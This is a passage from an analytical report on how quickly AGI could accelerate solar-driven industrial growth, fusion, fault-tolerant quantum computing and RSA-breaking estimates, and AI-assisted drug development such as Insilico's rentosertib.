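Binder measures this with a breakeven time, the time a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. One aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal with 62 terajoules of embodied energy a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. In an economy growing at a rate g per day, equipment is on average 1/g days old, so Binder multiplies each step's share of the payback time by (1 + breakeven time × g). Aluminium smelting accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days, and at a growth rate of 5% a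 day, building the smelters adds another 2.4 days.

Adding up all 36 processes in the same way gives:

payback time = 10.4 + 154g

The 154 is in days squared, because it is a sum of payback days multiplied by breakeven days. At the fastest possible rate, g equals 1 divided by the payback time, and so:

154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0

The positive solution is g ≈ 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of about 13 days. The payback time at that rate is nearly 19 days, so the factories add almost as much to it as the power system itself.

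Materials also take time to move through the supply chain, which ties up the energy used at the start. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. A new smelter has to warm up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack. These delays raise the doubling time to 16 days.

At that pace, a solar field with the output of one ARC could grow to match the output of 5,000 ARCs in a little over six months, compared with 36 years at one doubling every three years.

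### What the design needs

Nobody has built this system, and Binder used Claude to design the lightest plants and estimate how quickly robots could build them. Most would take two or three weeks. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days, which was exceptionally fast. If every plant took six months, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about 33 days, before counting delays in the supply of materials. Using factories as heavy as today's gives 32 days. So the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion that the physical limit on the doubling time is weeks rather than years.

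Some parts don't exist yet as commercial products. Perovskite tandem cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for complete panels. A somewhat lower efficiency would add less than a day to the payback time, since the panels account for so little of it. Durability is a bigger concern, because perovskites have to be kept dry. The battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. A more durable catalyst would make the battery slightly less efficient.

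Some elements would run short after a few doublings. At around 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

Land and permission are harder to model. Delivering 2 terawatts would take about 75,000 square kilometres of panels, an area nearly the size of Scotland, and robots would have to replace all of them every year. Replacing them would use only about 3% of the system's energy output. But the panels' film contains lead, and neighbours might object to square kilometres of it wearing out nearby every year. A country that wanted to keep its solar fields would probably switch to heavier, longer-lasting panels once growth slowed.

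### Chips and robots

Fast energy growth alone would not make the economy double every two weeks. In Binder's model of today's industries, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to between five and six. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with his solar design but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains.

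One reader of the series' first part doubted that even very high spending could double the production of advanced semiconductors every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but said he had not investigated the question in detail. Even a small part can delay everything else if nobody can make it faster. Much also depends on how much computing each robot needs. In Binder's central estimate, one server replaces more than a hundred workers, but his range spans a factor of 10,000.

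Robots may also be too clumsy. The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reviews the jobs that a self-expanding economy would require and finds that only about a third of the work requires hands. More than half either disappears or could be done remotely, 6% is driving and operating machines, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. Much of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange it to suit simple grippers.

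Binder guesses that today's machines could not do a few per cent of the work, especially threading loose cables and repairing things by touch where nobody can see. People could do these jobs in the meantime. As Binder points out, if humans had to keep one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That assumes the people who did the other 19 tasks can learn the remaining one, which is more plausible for plugging in cables than for repairing chip-making equipment.

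### Whether it would happen

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but thinks we can learn "very little about its likelihood" from the analysis. This seems right, because turning an upper limit on growth into a forecast requires further assumptions about what people will want and allow. Binder's work is more useful for testing objections to rapid growth, since it makes it hard to argue that energy or raw materials would rule it out.

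Politics is the most obvious obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, include regulation among nine arguments against a roughly tenfold rise in economic growth. Governments might ban autonomous factories, and local residents might block solar fields and power lines. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher admits that building bans have pushed the price of housing in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he points to China and Dubai, where whole cities went up quickly, and expects builders to go wherever they are allowed.

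Binder likewise argues that a ban would have to cover every country, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. Fear of falling behind a rival makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee a quick start. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting a calendar date, but a five-year delay would more than double Binder's four-year estimate of the lag after AGI.

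Forecasters on Metaculus don't expect anything as extreme as a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun, soon after AGI. In about November 2025, 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3% in answer to will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024).

Such a low number is compatible with Binder's yearly doubling. According to 80,000 Hours, Earth receives thousands of times as much solar energy as people use, and the hardest limit to overcome is how much waste heat the planet can radiate into space. Collecting 5% of the sunlight would provide about 500 times present energy use, which is nine doublings away. At one doubling a year, that would take nine years, so there would be little reason to start on a Dyson swarm within five. At one every 16 days, it would take under five months, so the forecasters presumably think growth that fast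 is very unlikely to begin within a few years of AGI.

### What fast solar growth would mean for fusion

Binder considers fusion only briefly. In principle, fossil fuel, nuclear and solar plants could all take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them. But fission plants are large and slow to build, and he expects fusion plants to be worse.

Suppose that a fusion plant also took 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, but that builders had to use that energy two years before the plant first ran, roughly the average wait if construction takes four years. By his method, the fastest possible doubling time would then be about five months instead of one week. Robots could shorten construction, but they would also shorten it for solar fields, which can start working a section at a time.

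If solar power grew this quickly, fusion might work and still supply very little of the world's energy. AGI could help engineers build a working fusion plant within a few years, but the growth in solar power could leave little reason to build a second. A forecast of fusion's share of energy therefore also requires a forecast of solar power.

A growing energy supply also makes any given share harder to reach. Metaculus forecasters expect the world to use about 422,000 terawatt-hours a year five years after AGI, or 2.4 times as much as now. Supplying a tenth of that with fusion would take about 12,000 plants like ARC, compared with 5,000 at today's energy use. Yet by late 2025, the Metaculus forecast that fusion would supply a tenth of the world's energy within five years of AGI had risen from 12% to 20%. If the forecasters were imagining a world that can build so many plants so quickly, they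 may have given too little thought to what else it could build.

Fusion could still be useful where sunlight is weak or land is scarce, and on spacecraft far from the sun. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* expects fusion to outperform solar power once there are enough superhuman AIs to design it. That might happen if the AIs designed a small reactor that factories could mass-produce like cars. It would have to be much easier to build than ARC, and it would compete with plastic solar film that robots can unroll in a field.

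## Quantum computers

Building a useful quantum computer is partly a mathematical problem, like those AI solved in 2026, and partly a manufacturing problem, like building a fusion plant. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers cut the estimated size of the machine needed for one famous task by a factor of about 20. Engineers would still have to use better parts and build a machine hundreds of times larger than any that exists.

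An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum version, can be in a combination of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. A full description of 300 qubits can take 2^300 amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits gives only one result, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer and pick the best. Its program has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

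The two most important uses of quantum computers are breaking encryption and simulating chemistry. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of a large number, which would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The usual test is to factor an RSA number 2,048 bits long. In chemistry, ordinary computers struggle to calculate the combined behavior of many electrons exactly. In 2021 Joonho Lee, Ryan Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with four million qubits would need under four days to calculate the energy of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers have worked out on paper how a quantum computer could do both tasks, so the next milestone is a machine that can do one of them.

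News reports about quantum computers often cover calculations that are very hard for ordinary computers. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), for example, describes a machine that used 70 error-corrected qubits for a task that would take ordinary supercomputers years. This is progress, but such a calculation doesn't necessarily help break codes or solve problems in chemistry.

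### Noise and logical qubits

Qubits lose their information easily. On Willow, a superconducting chip that Google announced in December 2024, they keep it for about 70 microseconds on average. The best operations on pairs of qubits fail about once in a thousand tries, but factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations.

Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the most studied method, the physical qubits form a square grid. About half of them hold the data. The others repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits still agree in certain ways, without revealing the data. An ordinary computer program called a decoder then uses the failed checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

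The size of the grid is called its distance, d. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits and can correct any combination of up to (d − 1)/2 errors. A larger grid can tolerate more errors, but it also contains more qubits that can fail. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, explains that enlarging the code helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Above it, encoding makes things worse. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) puts the surface code's threshold at about 0.7% to 1.1% under realistic conditions.

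Below the threshold, increasing the distance by two divides the logical error rate by Λ (lambda), which is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate. In a Google experiment published in 2023, Λ was barely above 1. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reports a Λ of 2.14 on Willow. At distance 7, the logical qubit had a 0.143% chance of an error in each cycle of checks (about a millionth of a second) and lasted more than twice as long as its best physical qubit.

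These two numbers are enough to estimate the size of a better logical qubit:

error at distance d = 0.00143 / Λ^((d − 7)/2)

To reach one error in a million cycles, the error rate has to fall 1,430-fold. At a Λ of 2.14, this takes ten steps, since nine reduce the rate only about 940-fold and ten reduce it about 2,000-fold. Each step adds two to the distance, so ten steps raise it from 7 to 27. That requires 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, which matches Google Quantum AI's figure. If Λ were 4, six steps would be enough, giving a distance of 19 and requiring 721 qubits. The table also includes a stricter target of one error in 10^15 cycles, which one design for breaking RSA requires.

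| Λ | For one error in a million cycles | For one error in 10^15 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | Distance 27, 1,457 qubits | Distance 81, 13,121 qubits |
| 4 | Distance 19, 721 qubits | Distance 49, 4,801 qubits |
| 10 | Distance 15, 449 qubits | Distance 33, 2,177 qubits |

The lower rows are pessimistic because they keep Willow's error rate at distance 7, which better physical qubits would also reduce. If physical errors halved, Λ would double to about 4.3 and the error at distance 7 would fall about 16-fold. Distance 15 would then be enough for an error rate of one in a million, reducing the number of qubits by more than two thirds.

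A count of logical qubits therefore means little without their error rate. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, about eight each. Quantinuum's physical qubits are trapped ions, which have lower error rates than Willow's qubits, but a logical qubit that small is still far from an error rate of one in 10^15.

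### A smaller machine on paper

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million. Both papers assume the same hardware, a square grid of superconducting qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

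It came mainly from three ideas. The first was approximate arithmetic. The 2019 method needed more than 6,000 logical qubits to hold its numbers. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to calculate with small pieces of the numbers, but their method needed about 1,000 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney eliminated nearly all of those extra operations and reduced the number of logical qubits to about 1,400.

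The second idea was to store idle logical qubits more densely. Most logical qubits are idle at any moment, and an extra layer of error checks reduces the physical qubits each idle one needs from 1,352 to 430. The third was a more efficient way to make "magic states", specially prepared qubits that the surface code uses up in operations it can't perform directly. The storage for idle qubits takes about 550,000 physical qubits, the active ones take 177,000, and the area that makes and uses magic states takes 170,000. Gidney rounds the total of about 898,000 up to a million.

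The smaller machine is also much slower. Twenty million qubits working for eight hours amount to 160 million qubit-hours, while Gidney's 898,000 would need about five days, or 107 million qubit-hours. The number of qubits fell 22-fold, but the qubit-hours fell by only a third. Needing fewer qubits is still very useful, because waiting five days is much easier than building another 19 million qubits.

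Gidney sees no way to get another tenfold reduction without assuming different hardware, as the lowest estimates of 2026 do. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives an estimate of 100,000 physical qubits, using codes that pack information more densely than the surface code. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google researchers object that this design connects each qubit to ten others, some of them far away, and would need to run for nearly a month. They think such chips could be harder to make than larger, simpler ones. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) assumes qubits made from atoms instead of superconducting circuits.

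The lowest of these figures comes from the French company Alice & Bob. Its "cat qubits" store information in microwaves in a way that makes one of the two basic kinds of error, a flip between 0 and 1, extremely rare. The error-correcting code then has to correct only the other kind. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Londe (2026) calculates that about 23,000 cat qubits could break RSA.

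| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with links between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten links per qubit, some of them long |
| Londe, 2026 | 23,000 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits that flip about once a century |

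Londe's machine would need 45,000 cat qubits if they flipped about once an hour. Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, warns that headlines will get the estimate wrong. Most of the drop after 2025 comes from assuming components that nobody has yet made in large numbers, so a headline saying "20 million to 23,000" would wrongly suggest an 870-fold improvement in the same thing.

People came up with all three ideas behind Gidney's estimate. The summary of Londe's paper doesn't mention AI either, though it may have been used for calculations or programming. This kind of work should suit AI well, because a computer can count the operations in a proposed method and check many of its steps. AGI could probably find whatever savings remain within months. If Gidney is right that few remain for ordinary hardware, most of the time after that would go into building the machine.

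### What AI does now

AI's clearest contribution so far is in decoding. Google Quantum AI analysed the same Willow data with a neural network and with a more traditional decoder that matches up failed checks. The neural network gave a Λ of 2.14 and an error of 0.143% at distance 7, while the traditional decoder gave 2.04 and 0.171%. By the formula above, the traditional decoder would need distance 29 and 1,681 physical qubits to reach one error in a million. The neural network would need 13% fewer qubits, with no change to the chip.

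However, the network was too slow to use during a calculation. It took 24 microseconds per cycle, while Willow produces new data every 1.1 microseconds. If the decoder falls behind, a backlog builds up and the calculation stalls. In December 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI described a successor, AlphaQubit 2, which takes less than a microsecond per cycle for surface codes up to distance 11. Gidney's machine needs distance 25, which has about five times as many checks per cycle as distance 11.

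AI also helps keep qubits tuned. Their properties drift, and operators normally stop the machine to recalibrate it, which is a problem if a calculation lasts 12 hours. In late 2025, Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning to train a program to adjust the controls during error correction. When they deliberately made the settings drift, the program made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. In machines that use atoms as qubits, laser beams have to move each atom into place. A Chinese team led by Jian-Wei Pan reported in 2025 that an AI system could arrange 2,024 atoms in 60 milliseconds.

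The gains in finding codes and circuits are smaller so far. DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, published in 2025, searches for ways to do a calculation with fewer magic states. It beat earlier automatic methods, but for some of the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm it only matched the best human designs. In late 2024, Jan Olle, Florian Marquardt and colleagues described an AI agent that discovered, from scratch, error-correcting codes that use up to 25 physical qubits. All these systems are older and much more specialised than the general models that proved theorems in 2026.

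Engineers choose the shapes and frequencies of a quantum chip's qubits so that neighbours don't disturb each other. As with stellarators, they test each design in a slow simulation, and a neural-network surrogate can replace part of that simulation. But microscopic defects in the finished chip also cause errors, and simulations can't predict where they will be.

### Building and testing

Gidney's design would need as many qubits as 8,600 Willow chips contain. Superconducting qubits work only within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, inside refrigerators that take days to cool down. If a cable is faulty, technicians have to warm the machine up, repair it and cool it again. The refrigerators also use helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium, so its supply can't grow quickly.

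Today each superconducting qubit needs its own control wires from outside the refrigerator. The heat from the wires for a million qubits would overwhelm the cooling, so engineers have to put electronics inside the refrigerator or have qubits share wires. They also have to link many chips together. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it had joined two refrigerated modules and cooled them as a single space. IBM designed the modules for a system that will eventually link hundreds of chips.

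Some sources of error become noticeable only when a machine's error rate is already very low. In Google's earlier experiments, high-energy particles hit the chip about once every ten seconds and caused so many errors at once that no code could get below one error in a million cycles. After engineers redesigned part of the circuit to prevent this, Google Quantum AI ran a simpler error-correcting code, which corrects only one kind of error but reaches very low error rates with few qubits. Its error rate stopped falling at about one in 10^10 cycles because of a different kind of error burst, which occurred about once an hour, affected around 30 neighbouring qubits and had no known cause.

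That chip had 72 qubits. If the frequency of such bursts rises in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit machine would have about four every second. Gidney's design needs error rates 100,000 times lower than the level at which Google's code stopped improving, so engineers would have to find and remove the cause of the bursts, or design a code that works despite them.

Researchers might then find another problem that the first one had hidden. At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, one logical qubit would take 35 years to run 10^15 cycles, which is too long to confirm such a low error rate directly. Running in parallel, 1,500 logical qubits would complete the same total in about nine days. Researchers can learn a lot before they have that many by adding errors deliberately or using simpler codes, and AI could suggest better tests of this kind. But a rare fault that nobody has thought of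 may show up only once the large machine exists.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each new generation of chips takes eight months, with two for design and analysis, four for making the chips, and two for cooling and measuring them. If engineers need ten generations, the work takes 80 months. AI that does the design and analysis ten times faster reduces this only to 62 months, because the other steps still take six months per generation (Amdahl's law). If the AI also learns enough from each chip that engineers need only five generations, the total falls to 31 months.

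Money can shorten the physical part as well. IBM said in November 2025 that moving production to a more modern factory had at least halved the time needed to build a new processor. Factories can also make many designs at once, so a company with AGI might try 50 chip designs in each generation instead of a few. This makes the development of quantum chips easier to speed up than that of fusion plants, since building 50 plants to compare designs would be impractical.

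### Roadmaps and their record

IBM has published plans with target dates since 2020. It promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and delivered all three on time. In 2022 it added a plan for a machine with more than 4,000 qubits in 2025, but later dropped it in favour of smaller chips with fewer errors. *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the company now plans to connect two next-generation processors in 2027. IBM's good record of making chips with a stated number of qubits is weaker evidence that it can meet a target for reliable calculations, which are harder to achieve.

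IBM's main target is Starling, a machine due in 2029. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* says it should perform 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. One run of Gidney's method needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million of the most demanding operations, so Starling would be too small by a factor of about seven on both measures. In June 2026 IBM (2026) kept the 2029 date and said it would invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years. IBM (2026) announced that in October it entered the third stage of a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which independent experts test whether a company can build such a machine.

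Google has kept to its schedule less closely. It hoped to beat ordinary supercomputers at some task by the end of 2017 and announced in October 2019 that it had done so. In 2021 it set 2029 as the date for a useful error-corrected computer. The third of six milestones on its roadmap is a logical qubit that uses about 1,000 physical qubits and makes one error in a million cycles. Reaching it would require a Λ of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 if the error rate at distance 7 stayed the same.

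In October 2026 Google showed that magic state cultivation, the less resource-intensive way of making magic states, works on a real chip (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026, *Bringing the magic*). The method was only two years old, and the chip, Willow, was almost two years old. The technique reduced errors about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000 (Rojas, 2026, *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*), but Gidney's estimate requires one in ten million.

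The best-known forecast for code-breaking is a yearly survey. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a machine able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. Depending on how one interprets the answers, the average was 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15, so it passes 50% between the mid-2030s and about 2040. Gidney's design and Londe's smallest one would both miss the 24-hour limit. Londe's method could finish in 1.25 hours, but only with 611,000 cat qubits.

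The year before, the ten-year figures were 14% to 34%. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that this rise means much. The number of experts has fallen from 37 to 26 in two years, and one of the answers they can choose covers 30% to 70%, so a few people can move the average a lot. The surveys from 2019 to 2021 also gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. According to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. Project Eleven (2026), which studies the quantum threat to blockchains, puts the date at 2033 in its main scenario, 2030 in an optimistic one and 2042 in a pessimistic one.

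Hardly any published forecasts of quantum computers start from AGI. The *AI 2027* scenario has quantum computers in 2029, soon after superintelligence, but does not specify what they can do. IBM expects to deliver its Starling quantum computer that year with or without AGI, and that might be enough to count. Forecasting a code-breaking machine in 2029 would be much bolder. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds the best machines of 2026 about 400 to 500 times too small to break the encryption used by Bitcoin, even by some of the lower estimates of the size needed.

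If AGI arrived in November 2030, as in the earlier fusion examples, the other forecasts would imply lags of two or three years (Project Eleven's main scenario) and about five to ten years (the survey). These lags are probably too long if AGI speeds up the work, unless the forecasters already allowed for that. They could also be too short, because no company has yet combined good qubits, long-distance links and a large machine.

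### Whether AI would make quantum computers less useful

AI might solve the chemistry problems on ordinary computers before a large quantum computer exists. Neural networks trained on earlier calculations can already predict how many molecules and materials behave, using a tiny fraction of the usual computation. In 2023 Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage across chemistry and did not find it. FeMoco had been a favourite example of a problem that needs a quantum computer, but early in 2026 Chan's group reported calculating the energy of the standard FeMoco model on ordinary computers, with about the accuracy chemists want.

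This group relied more on a better understanding of the molecule than on raw computing power, and AGI should accelerate that kind of progress. Quantum computers may keep an advantage in simulating materials in which many electrons strongly affect one another, and in following a reaction over time. They could also supply AI with accurate training examples for the hardest molecules. But if AI handled most of the cases that drug and battery companies pay for, investors would have less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on quantum machines, much as cheap solar power could reduce the demand for fusion.

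Code-breaking is different, because nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the standard formula for the best known method, a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 30 billion times as much computing. More chips and better programming won't make up that difference, but a new mathematical idea could, and nobody has proved that none exists.

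AI has already found weaknesses elsewhere. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that should resist quantum computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported the call for better encryption (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

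If most systems have changed their encryption by the time a large quantum computer exists, it will have far fewer codes to break, but it could still read messages copied before the change. Townsend (2026), in *Quantum and Cybersecurity*, describes this threat of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies record encrypted data today and keep it until they have a machine that can decrypt it.

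## New medicines

Drug developers test their designs on people, so they have to go slowly enough to avoid harming them, whereas engineers can throw away a quantum chip that doesn't work and build another. Drug developers also often wait months or years to see whether a treatment works. By July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

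### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, most often a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists design molecules that block or activate it, test them on cells and animals, and choose one as the candidate. In Phase 1, doctors give the candidate to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy ones, to check that it is safe. Phase 2 tests it on patients to find a good dose and look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator such as the FDA then reviews the results.

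The durations and pass rates below are rough averages, and they vary a lot between diseases.

| Step | Usual time | Share that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Test safety in animals and prepare the first trial | 1 to 2 years | | Laboratory work and waiting for animals |
| Phase 1 | 1 to 2 years | 50% | Recruiting people and waiting for their bodies |
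| Phase 2 | 2 to 3 years | 30% | The same |
| Phase 3 | 3 to 4 years | 60% | The same |
| Review | About 1 year | 90% | Thinking and legal procedure |

The first duration comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that develops drugs with AI. According to OpenAI, clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski explains that the process is slow on purpose, to make sure drugs are safe and effective.

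Multiplying the four pass rates gives about 8%, so more than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, often because the drug acts on the wrong target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies may discover such a mistake only years later.

### How much faster the research could go

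*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could speed up the research that comes before trials. It divides a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing a paper, and classes eight as cognitive and one, carrying out experiments, as physical. It collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

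Most of the speed-ups were either less than threefold or very large. Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude from the small ones that current AI could make cognitive and physical tasks about twice as fast. They estimate from the large ones that much more capable AI could do cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

The large speedup figures come from narrow tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style science article in eight minutes, while human editors take 10 to 40 hours to write one. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, which would have taken a person almost a year at half a day each. The robot saved time by handling 16 samples at once and working through the night, but the individual chemical reactions were no faster.

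Some waiting can't be shortened, because cells have to grow and tumours have to develop. The paper therefore applies the same reasoning as Amdahl's law to a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work that AI can speed up, and 3 months of biology that it can't. If AI does both kinds of work twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months. With the upper estimates, which are 100 times faster for cognitive work and 25 times faster for physical work, it takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time.

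That result depends on counting ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, although both consist mostly of waiting. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. If ethics approval still took three months and peer review four, the project would take about 10.5 months, which is only 3.4 times faster. But researchers can start their next project before a paper comes out, so the publication delay may matter less than this suggests.

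Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for designing experiments, and seven of the eight thought the estimates were too high for forming hypotheses and carrying out experiments. The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for paperwork, and all eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be a real limit. The sample was very small, and the survey preceded AI's successes in mathematics in 2026. But biologists have no equivalent of Lean for checking which of a thousand hypotheses is right.

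The study covers research only up to publication, so it leaves out drug trials and approval. Simulations could also make the speed-up larger by replacing some experiments, but the study leaves this out too.

### A 12-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with two years of thinking, three of laboratory work, and seven of trials and review. The upper estimates from Hebenstreit and colleagues are that thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. If trials and review still took seven years, the drug would take 2/100 + 3/25 + 7, or about 7.1 years.

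| Assumption | Years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 1 |
| Thinking and laboratory work 2 times faster | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking 100 times and laboratory work 25 times faster | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, with trials and review taking half as long | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| The same, but one year of animal tests can't be shortened | 4.6 | 2.6 |

With the upper estimates, five years of thinking and laboratory work shrink to less than two months, so speeding up that work further would save almost no time. Halving the time spent on trials and review would save another three and a half years.

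If AGI arrived in November 2030 and the programme began then, the drug would be approved in early 2038 if trials and review took as long as they do today, or in mid-2034 if they took half as long. Drugs already in trials when AGI arrived would reach patients sooner, though AGI would have contributed little to most of them.

All these figures assume that the first candidate works, which happens about 8% of the time. If two candidates fail in Phase 2 before a third succeeds, and researchers need the results of each trial to design the next drug, each failure adds about four years at today's trial speed. The total is then about 15 years, or 8 if trials take half as long. Amodei expects a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which is enough time to test only one candidate at today's trial speed, or three in sequence if trials took half as long.

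### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the first drug to reach Phase 3 after AI both found its target and designed the molecule, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026). The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

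In 2019 Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. Within one class of proteins, it ranked TNIK first, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first molecules attached to TNIK well, but Ren and colleagues report that they dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver extracts. Chemists had to make and test improved versions before they had a drug candidate.

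The dates in the table come mainly from *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and from Insilico's announcements.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and design the candidate | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Test it in animals and prepare the first human test | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| Test it in healthy volunteers and prepare Phase 2 | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 |
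| Phase 2a, the first trial in patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Analyse the results and prepare Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 and review | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 expected |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose on 9 September. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

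Insilico says the industry normally takes 30 to 48 months to design a candidate, and by that figure AI saved between one year and two and a half. If the drug wins approval in 2029 or 2030, the whole programme will have taken 10 or 11 years. Without that saving it would have taken 11 to 13.5 years, so AI would have made the programme 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast overall.

The longest stage so far was the 25 months between the last patient visit in Phase 2a and the first dose in Phase 3. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported that Insilico hoped to start a Phase 2b trial with about 270 patients by the second half of 2025. The company later decided to skip Phase 2b in China and go straight to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Much of this stage probably went into analysis, planning and talks with regulators,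 so AGI might have saved more time here than in the design stage.

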